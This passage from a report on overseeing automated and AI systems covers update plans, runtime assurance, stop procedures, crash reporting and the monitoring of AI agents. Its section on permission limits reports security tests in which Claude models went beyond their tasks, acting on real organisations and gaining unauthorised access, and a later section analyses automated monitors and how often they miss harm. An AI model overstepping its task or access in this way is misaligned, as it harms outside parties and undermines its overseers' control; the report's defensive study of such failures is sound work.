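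Very few results have been published for updates made under a plan. One set is for Fibresolve, software that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, on CT scans. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and result on a breathing test, and falls back on the first version when any of these is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people who work for the manufacturer, compares both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The second version detected the disease in three more of the 83 patients who had it, and chance could explain both gains.

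The plan allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the new version passed easily. But a 10-point margin is generous for software with a starting sensitivity of 41%, because losing 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the first version found. The company had also used the same 300 patients to validate the first version, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list as a limitation. None of the patients had supplied training data. The study is reasonable evidence that the update did no serious damage, but it did not measure how the new version performs in hospitals that use it.

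### When a supplier changes the underlying model

A change control plan assumes that the maker controls the model. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that companies offering closed models over the internet often do not reveal the training and update process that such a plan must document.

Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts discharge letters. The software company sends each patient's notes to a general-purpose model that belongs to a third company, which can update the model or withdraw it. The change rules described above offer the hospital little help. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bank that uses the same model to summarise loan files is in a similar position, because SR 26-2 excludes generative models. Both have three main protections:

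| Protection | How it works | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Each request names a fixed version of the model instead of the latest one | Changes to the supplier's filters or servers under the same version name |
| Regression tests | The software company reruns a fixed set of cases before each change and on a schedule, to find anything that has got worse | Errors in kinds of case that the set lacks, and brief faults between runs |
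| Contractual notice | The supplier must announce changes and withdrawals in advance | Changes the supplier considers too small to announce, and effects it does not know about |

Version pinning prevents most unexpected changes, but only until the supplier withdraws the pinned version. The software company's instructions to the model need a version number too, because rewording them can alter the letters as much as a new model can.

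Regression tests can miss rare errors even in familiar kinds of cases. If a new model leaves a drug allergy out of one letter in 200, a test of 300 letters has a 22% chance of including no such omission (0.995³⁰⁰). If the software company rewrites the model's instructions until the letters pass, it needs new cases for the final check because it has reused the test set.

Notice is useful only if it gives the hospital enough time to test and introduce a replacement. Suppose the hospital needs three weeks to test a new model, six weeks to run it silently and four weeks to train staff and release it in stages, a total of 91 days. With 60 days' notice, it would have no validated tool for a month. The hospital can negotiate a longer notice period, keep a second validated model in reserve, or make sure doctors have time to write the letters themselves. Its contract is usually with the software company,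 which must therefore obtain at least as much notice from the model's supplier.

If the supplier changed its filters without announcing it, and the change affected a kind of letter missing from the test set, all three protections would miss it and only checks on real letters could find it.

### Grade

Predetermined change control plans are partly established for medical devices. The maker sets numerical limits in advance, and an inspector who has the old and new versions and the locked test set can repeat the comparison. We lack evidence that updates made under these plans maintain or improve performance in working hospitals. The practice is unproven in other fields.

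Version pinning, regression tests and contracts that require notice are unproven in every field as protection against supplier changes. No published measurements from deployments show how many harmful changes any of the three prevents, and regression tests have no agreed pass mark. An inspector can confirm from the logs which version the software requested, but not which model the supplier ran.

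## Limiting and stopping a system, and reporting failures

Testing a corrected version of a faulty system can take weeks. Until the corrected version is ready, the deployer has to limit the old one or switch it off. Some failures happen too quickly for a person to decide which to do. Much of the evidence on limits and stops comes from automated vehicles, which must often react within seconds on public roads.

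### Safeguards that do not wait for a person

| Safeguard | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | A shuttle drives only on mapped roads, below 40 km/h and never in heavy rain | The shuttle does not detect that the rain has become heavy |
| Checks on inputs and outputs | An insulin pump refuses any dose above a fixed maximum | A dose below the maximum is still wrong for the patient |
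| Abstention | The haemorrhage tool gives no result when it is uncertain | The tool is confident and wrong |
| Backup controller | Simple, verified software takes over from a learned autopilot | A faulty altimeter shows the aircraft higher than it is |

Operating limits also let a company narrow a system's use before it understands a fault. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo, the largest US operator of paid driverless taxis, suspended its freeway service and recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A rule to avoid construction zones would have been a weaker limit, because it would have worked only if the cars recognised them.

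### Runtime assurance in aviation

Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use a controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, under the supervision of simpler software. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft, describes how to bound a complex function in this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains the parts, which work in this order:

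1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor compares the state of the aircraft, such as its height and speed, with a safety boundary that engineers set in advance.
3. Decision logic passes the command on while the aircraft is safely inside the boundary. Near the boundary, it switches to the safety controller.
4. The safety controller carries out a recovery simple enough for engineers to verify, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
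5. The complex controller can resume once the aircraft is well inside the boundary. Requiring some extra distance prevents rapid switching back and forth.

Suppose an aircraft descends at 50 metres per second over flat ground. The safety controller needs half a second to respond and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 20 metres per second squared. With a buffer of 30 metres, it must take over at this height:

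takeover height = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration) + buffer = 25 + 62.5 + 30 = 117.5 metres

The buffer covers an altimeter error of up to 30 metres. If the altimeter reads 60 metres too high, the safety controller takes over at a true height of 57.5 metres instead of the 87.5 metres it needs. The aircraft then crashes even though all the software works as designed. A larger buffer would prevent this but would interrupt safe flights near the ground more often.

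The ground-collision system on US F-16 fighters works on this principle, using a predefined roll and pull-up to recover the aircraft. The US Air Force has used it since 2014, and it has saved at least ten pilots. Its record shows that automatic takeover works in service, but it doesn't show that takeover can contain a learned controller, because the system supervises human pilots.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that Simplex limits the learned controller's authority without verifying the controller. Engineers still have to verify everything else, which is difficult when the best available backup is also complex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that advance verification with checks during operation. Software accepts a command only if the system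 would still have a safe plan to follow afterwards, and otherwise uses the last plan that passed this check. In the paper's case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The backup should not share the main controller's faults. *GURU* (2026) draws on experience in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault common to every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. The problem is harder in cars, because a monitor that has to locate pedestrians may depend on the same learned perception as the controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the design to perception. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard for learned components in aviation.

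### Abstention and conformal prediction

A system that abstains needs a rule for deciding when it is too uncertain to answer. Conformal prediction derives this rule from cases with known answers. The software gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and the method guarantees how often the set will include the correct one.

Suppose a hospital has 19 head scans with confirmed diagnoses and wants the set to include the correct answer at least 90% of the time:

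1. For each scan, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the haemorrhage tool gave to the correct answer. A high score means the tool did badly.
2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose this score is 0.70.
3. For each new scan, it includes every answer that would score 0.70 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

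| Probability of a bleed | Answers in the set | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Bleed | Flags the scan |
| 55% | Bleed, no bleed | Abstains and sends the scan to a radiologist |
| 10% | No bleed | Does not flag the scan |

The guarantee holds because, if the new scan comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined list. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. This 90% is an average over many possible samples of old scans. With any one sample of 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%. With 1,000 scans, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

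The guarantee covers all scans together, so the error rate can exceed 10% for some groups of scans. If the tool abstains on 300 of 1,000 scans, its sets for those scans can't be wrong because they contain both answers. All 100 permitted errors could then fall among the other 700 scans, an error rate of 14% when the tool answers. In a clinic where 2% of patients have a bleed, the tool could miss every bleed and still meet the 90% target. The hospital can prevent this by calculating a separate limit from confirmed bleeds alone.

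Drift weakens the guarantee because the new scans no longer resemble the old ones. If 30% of correct answers score above 0.70 on a new scanner, instead of 10%, the sets for that scanner include the correct answer only 70% of the time. If that scanner produces half of all scans, the overall rate falls to 80%. The tool may not abstain more often, because it can give wrong answers with high confidence. The hospital needs recently confirmed diagnoses to detect the fall and calculate a new limit.

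### What a working stop needs

Abstention deals with single cases. Stopping a whole system takes more preparation, as these invented arrangements show:

| Part | Driverless shuttle | Breast screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two sensors disagree for half a second | Missed cancers cross the alarm limit |
| Authority | The software, a remote operator or a police officer | The senior radiologist, without a manager's approval |
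| Safe state | Parked at the roadside with the doors unlocked | Tool off, and two radiologists read every mammogram |
| Continued service | A replacement bus with a driver | Extra reading sessions |
| Rehearsal | Stops on a test track and in a simulator | One morning without the tool each quarter |

Stopping a system in the safe state that Article 14 calls for can be easier than continuing the service without it. A clinic that had reduced its staff in line with the 44% cut in reading work in the MASAI trial would face 79% more reading when it switched the tool off (1 ÷ 0.56 = 1.79). If it can't find staff to do the extra reading, its managers will be tempted to keep a faulty tool running.

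Rehearsals reveal practical problems, such as a password that only one absent employee knows. A stop that works in all 20 drills could still plausibly fail up to 14% of the time, by the same calculation as for rare errors in validation. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 successes with no failures, which is realistic for automated tests but not for staff drills.

### When stopping is dangerous

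UN vehicle rules call a vehicle's safe state a "mitigated risk condition", which is accurate because stopping reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Another car may hit a vehicle that stops in a motorway lane, and an insulin pump that switches itself off leaves the patient without insulin.

Stopped vehicles can also harm people who aren't in them. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describing a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles. He told Bloomberg that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

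Many cars may also need help at once. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage brought public scrutiny of driverless cars in the city. Waymo said part of the trouble in a December 2025 outage arose because cars at dark traffic lights sent a surge of requests, which delayed replies from its remote staff.

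Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, each car requests help once every five hours, and each request takes a minute to handle. The requests keep fewer than two operators busy on average, so a team of five can easily handle them. If a power cut makes each car request help every ten minutes, the company needs 50 operators. The company should therefore rehearse a citywide failure as well as the failure of one car, and program each car to do something safe when nobody answers.

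### Handing control to a person

Many automated cars can ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 113 km/h (70 mph), a car travels about 85 metres in that time. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a simulator at that speed, asking them to take over when nothing was urgent. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres.

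A design based on the average time drivers take to resume control would fail many of them. These times also show only when drivers resumed control, and steering well may take longer. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins its own stop, though the car can act sooner in an emergency. Canada, representatives of four European countries or organisations, and others have proposed changes to the newer UN rules that would require the car to keep control and move to its safe state if the driver is not suitably engaged when the time runs out. The proposal is listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents from UN vehicle meetings.

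Some cars have no driver to hand control to. Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the cars comply with federal safety standards.

A British paper for the UN working group distinguishes four ways remote staff can support self-driving cars: disabling the automated system, monitoring the fleet, giving a car information while it continues to drive itself, and driving the car from a distance. Remote driving depends on a fast connection and can itself cause crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, mentions that Tesla classified a crash as a remote operator collision in a report to NHTSA.

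### Rules for automated vehicles

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The other is a global technical regulation that each participating country must consider for its own law. A country that can't adopt it is expected to explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

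Both texts rely mainly on three duties for the manufacturer. It must run a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and reducing risks. It must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. It must also monitor vehicles in service and report what it finds. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a car that will meet situations no test track can reproduce, but two authorities could judge the same safety case differently.

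The texts leave gaps around stopping:

- SAE points out that a manufacturer must report a car's failure to reach its safe state but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the text does not define (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).
- The draft regulation mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).
- Britain has asked the working group to clarify what a manufacturer must record and report after a stop, and whether the automated system should then be disabled.

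In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires a safety case. NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

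In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and journeys without a responsible person on board need a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold relevant safety information from the regulator or give false information. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

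### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its system did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres), according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

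Staying at the first stop would have been far safer here, although pulling over is usually a better safe state than stopping in a lane. A rule against moving with a person under the car would not have helped, because the car had not detected that she was there. A rule to stay put after any impact until someone has checked the scene would have needed only a working impact sensor, but cars following it would sometimes block a road after a minor bump.

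Cruise employees met NHTSA by video call the next morning. They did not mention the dragging, and a technical fault kept the relevant part of their video from playing. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the report then or in its update ten days after the collision.

Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year for three years. In return, prosecutors deferred the charge. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* adds that NHTSA had fined the company $1.5 million, and that Cruise lost its state permit and temporarily halted all operations. In December 2024, its owner, General Motors, stopped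 funding the robotaxi business.

The US has since lengthened its reporting deadlines. Under the order in force in 2023, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian, and ten days to update the report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives them five days for the first report and until the 15th of the following month for new information. A company in Cruise's position could now correct its account about six weeks after the crash without missing a deadline, though the first report must still be truthful and include everything the company knows.

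In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of reports because verification would delay them and add to the burden on companies. Instead, it compares reports with police records, complaints and news coverage. In the Cruise case, NHTSA received the report and the evidence that contradicted it on the same day. Routinely comparing every serious crash report with the vehicle's video would address this failure without delaying the initial report.

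### Incident reporting duties compared

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles | Named manufacturers and operators | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or the towing of a vehicle after a fully automated car's crash | 5 days; monthly for certain lesser crashes |
| US medical devices | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
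| US medical devices | Hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| EU medical devices | Manufacturers | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |

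Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights law for the maker of a haemorrhage detector, because medical device law already covers harm to health. Like Article 72, it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

The rules differ most in how easily someone can recognise a reportable event. A car company has to report once it hears that an air bag deployed while the system was on or within 30 seconds after it switched off, even if nobody has verified the claim or knows who was at fault. A medical device report requires someone to suspect that the device contributed to the harm. If the haemorrhage tool misses a bleed and the patient dies, the doctors may attribute the death to the bleed and never ask about the software.

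The US vehicle rules also miss dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and its recall filing reported no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles.

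NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work. The European Commission has tested measures that might detect risky driving automatically, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88. This result is promising for monitoring, but the test used existing driving data and did not show that alerts based on these measures prevent crashes.

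#### Evidence of under-reporting

In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals. Hospitals had no legal duty to report problems then, so the figure can't describe current practice. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than 4 million newer reports. About 71% arrived within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event, and 9% arrived after more than six months. These figures cover only submitted reports, so they don't show how many events went unreported.

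The Cruise case proves that a vehicle report can be incomplete but not how often this happens. A regulator could estimate how many crashes are missing by comparing two sources. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes, the police record 50, and 40 appear in both:

estimated total = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100 crashes

The company would then have reported about 80% of its crashes. The method assumes that the two sources are independent, but serious crashes are more likely to appear in both, so the true number of missing crashes is probably higher.

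Outsiders find it harder to check the reports, partly because redactions limit what they can learn (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the written account and whether the car was inside its operating limits. The reports also omit total mileage, so a company with twice as many crashes as another may simply have driven twice as far. NHTSA can request the mileage in an investigation.

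### Grade

Runtime assurance is partly established in aviation. Engineers can define the boundary that triggers the backup as a number, and an inspector can replay recorded flights to see whether the backup took over in time. However, evidence is missing from in-service aircraft flown by learned controllers. Fixed operating limits on automated vehicles, such as a maximum speed or a mapped area, are also partly established. An inspector can check them against the vehicle's logs, but their effect on harm is unmeasured. Conformal prediction is partly established where the deployer regularly obtains ground truth, and unproven elsewhere.

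Stop procedures are unproven in every field. An inspector can repeat a drill, but there is no agreed pass mark for the whole procedure, which includes stopping in a suitable place and keeping the service running. The Cruise collision and cases of blocked emergency vehicles show that a stop can work mechanically and still cause harm.

Crash reporting for automated vehicles is partly established. It has clear triggers and deadlines, and an inspector with the company's crash data can check whether each report was complete and on time. NHTSA says the reports have informed numerous investigations but has not measured how much harm they prevent. Reporting errors made by medical AI is unproven, because hospitals often have no record linking a missed diagnosis to the software. Reporting under Article 73 of the EU AI Act is also unproven, because it has not begun.

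## Overseeing generative models and agents

The methods described so far work best for systems with one job, such as finding bleeds or driving a mapped route. A generative model can write almost any text, and an agent can act on what it writes, for example by sending a payment or changing a customer's record. Four properties of these systems weaken the earlier methods:

| Property | What it weakens | Why |
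|---|---|---|
| Open-ended output | Validation and monitoring against ground truth | Many different discharge letters are acceptable, and experts may disagree about which ones contain an error |
| Varying output | Regression tests, and rerunning a decision to investigate it | A system that passes a test once may fail the same test next time |
| Many uses | Validation for a stated use | Staff who have a model for summarising loan files may start asking it which loans to refuse |
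| Speed | Review before harm occurs | An agent can make hundreds of payments while a reviewer reads about one |

Because the output of generative models and agents can vary from run to run, even simple tests need many runs. If an agent makes a harmful error in 2% of its attempts at a task, a single run has a 98% chance of missing the error, and a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each of 40 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole task correctly only 67% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them.

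Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that agents are hard to oversee because control over them is divided. A bank may give an agent the goal of collecting overdue payments, but the agent chooses how to reach it. The underlying model's developer knows some of its weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may never learn of those weaknesses. The bank also learns less than usual from investigating a failure, because one bad action gives little indication of whether the agent will repeat it.

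### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

SR 26-2 excludes generative models and agents, but the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, now gives US examiners a separate framework for them. It covers ordinary banking uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it to mean artificial intelligence as defined in US law, including its "rapidly advancing capabilities". The agency prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person edited and approved it.

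The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human involvement and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | Question for the examiner | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the system do? | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose? | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions? | Human involvement, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
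| Oversight | Who monitors it, and who is accountable? | Governance, human involvement, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure and keep working? | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work? | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

Banks may rank their uses by the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how far the system decides and acts for itself) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Three invented uses show how the ranking might work:

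| Use | Consequence of failure | Transfer of agency | Human oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting internal memos | A colleague is misinformed | Low | An employee edits each memo | Low |
| Recommending loan refusals | An applicant unfairly loses a loan | Partial | An officer decides each case | Medium |
| Blocking suspicious payments | A customer can't pay the rent | Full | Staff check the next day | High |

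The third factor needs care because the loan tool is a medium risk only if measurements show that the officers catch a high share of its errors. If they approve nearly everything the tool recommends, the bank has given it more agency than the paperwork suggests, and it belongs in the highest-risk group.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework suggests choosing between them based on factors such as consequence, autonomy, reversibility and volume.

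None of this binds a bank. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework will still influence what examiners ask. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in July that examiners were already asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations.

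### Graduated review of AI-written code

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a more exact ranking for a single use, the code that agents write for banks and other regulated firms. Software assigns each coding task to one of three tiers:

| Tier | Example | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for credit approval | Approves the approach before the agent writes the code, then approves the release |
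| 2 | Updating the transfer screen of a banking app | Approves the release |
| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Steps in only if monitoring finds an anomaly |

The first tier covers code for functions that a regulator reserves for human oversight. The second covers code that customers use directly, and code that affects them indirectly if it involves personal data or the firm could not undo the change. For every tier, the firm keeps a record of the classification, the tests and the security scans. For the upper two tiers, it also records who reviewed the code and requires a signed authorisation.

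Kang intends uncertain cases to go to the first tier, which gets the strictest review, but the published rule assigns customer-facing code to the second tier before it checks for uncertainty. An internal task with an uncertain classification therefore gets stricter review than an equally uncertain customer-facing one. Checking for uncertainty before this step would fix the problem.

The rule for relaxing review is also weak. A type of task can move to a lower tier after 20 consecutive deployments without anomalies, if reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of its changes and the compliance department agrees. After 20 such deployments, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Careless review also makes it easier to qualify, because reviewers who approve everything have a rejection rate of zero. Kang recognises that reviewers tire and suggests tracking how long they spend and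 how often they change the code. Deliberately inserting errors for reviewers to find would test their attention more directly.

Using a mathematical model, Kang estimates that agents under graduated review keep 84% to 97% of the speed they would have without it. The proposal has no data from firms that have used the framework. Kang also compared the framework with published rules, including the Bank of Thailand's policy on AI. The comparison shows that the framework covers the topics in those rules, but it does not show that reviewers would catch faulty code.

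Reed and colleagues are less confident that an organisation can classify the risks in advance. They want regulation to become more active and to cover the companies that develop and adapt the AI, with the regulated firm still primarily responsible. They discuss having the firm, or even the regulator, monitor agents' actions and using guardrails to block unwanted ones, but expect agents' autonomy to make both less effective. They also warn that firms have an incentive to monitor little, because close monitoring produces evidence against them and without it they can plead ignorance.

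The two proposals suit different work. Code can wait in a test environment until someone approves it, so there is time to apply Kang's tiers. An agent that answers customers or moves money has no such pause unless the deployer builds one in. Reed and colleagues also warn that if many banks use agents built on similar models, those agents may all react to an event in the same way and cause rapid market movements. Neither kind of review within one firm would reveal this danger.

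### Permission limits

Permission limits restrict which tools an agent can use, which data it can read and how much it can do. Software outside the model has to enforce them, because the model may misinterpret or fail to follow a written instruction such as "never refund more than €200".

Suppose a shop lets an agent refund up to €200 per customer. The agent could still pay €200 to each of 10,000 customers, at a cost of €2 million, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. With a limit of €5,000 a day, and staff who check the refunds every three days, the largest possible loss is:

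maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices = €5,000 × 3 = €15,000

The deployer also has to consider permissions in combination. An agent that can read customers' medical records and send emails could disclose a diagnosis, although either permission alone might be harmless. Limits also don't prevent wrong actions that fall within them, such as a €150 refund to the wrong person.

Two sets of incidents in security testing show why these limits matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected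 real people and organisations. This rate is weak evidence of how often a bank's agent would exceed its task, because the test was a hacking exercise with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off.

AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

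Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A deployer should therefore try a few forbidden actions from inside the agent's environment before each launch and after each change, and confirm that the software blocks them.

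### Approving consequential actions

A person should still approve some of the actions that an agent is permitted to take. Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions a month, ten of which are seriously harmful. Checking every action for three minutes would take 50,000 hours a month, the work of more than 350 people. Checking only the riskiest 2% would take 1,000 hours, which eight people could handle.

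If those 20,000 actions include eight of the ten harmful ones, and reviewers catch 60% of the eight, approval prevents about five. The bank can prevent more by choosing better which actions to hold or by raising the reviewers' catch rate. Holding more actions takes more staff time and may make reviewers less attentive. Kang cites a deployment of coding agents at the software company Atlassian, where the high cost of human feedback greatly reduced the benefit.

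The approval screen should show the action itself, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, along with the original invoice. A summary written by the agent may omit the detail that would have made the reviewer refuse. The software must carry out exactly what the reviewer approved, and ask again if the amount or recipient changes. If nobody responds in time, the software should do nothing unless inaction is dangerous.

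### Sampling

Checking a random sample of completed actions is a good way to measure common errors. If reviewers examine 1,000 of the million actions and find 10 with minor mistakes, the bank can estimate an error rate of 1%, with a confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare harm. A random sample of 1,000 from the million actions has only a 1% chance of including any of the ten harmful ones. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the bank would have to check about 259,000 actions (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 25.9%).

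A sample is much more likely to include a harmful action if the bank samples more heavily where harm is likely. If eight of the harmful actions are among the 20,000 the bank rates riskiest, checking a random 5,000 of those gives a 90% chance of including at least one of the eight. The bank should still sample some actions it rates as safe, because its ratings may be wrong.

### Automated monitors and false alarms

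An automated monitor is software that checks every action an AI agent takes and can raise an alert or block the action. It can be a simple rule, such as a list of forbidden recipients, or another AI model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

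Suppose the bank's monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones:

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are true = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The monitor flags 1,009 of a million actions, and people can check those alerts in about 84 hours at five minutes each. But each true alert comes with about 111 false ones, so reviewers will get used to dismissing alerts. If they missed 30% of the true ones, as volunteers did with rare targets in the visual search experiment by Wolfe and others, the bank would stop six of the ten harmful actions instead of nine.

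Reducing false alarms changes the reviewers' work far more than improving detection does:

| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| First monitor, then a second that passes on 90% of true and 5% of false alerts | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |

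The last row assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both use the same model, the second may repeat the first one's false alarms and remove fewer of them than the table shows.

The monitor also has to be fast enough to prevent harm. If it blocks suspicious payments until someone has checked them, it does this but delays about 1,000 legitimate payments. If it only raises an alert, the money may be gone before anyone reads it. A bank could block large or irreversible payments and only raise alerts for the rest.

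#### Measuring what the monitor misses

The bank can measure false alarms by checking alerts, but harmful actions that the monitor misses produce no alerts. To measure those misses, the bank needs to test the monitor on known harmful examples, just as seeded errors are used to test human reviewers. If the monitor detects 90 of 100 varied examples, its true detection rate for examples of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The rate could be much lower for harmful actions that the testers did not imagine.

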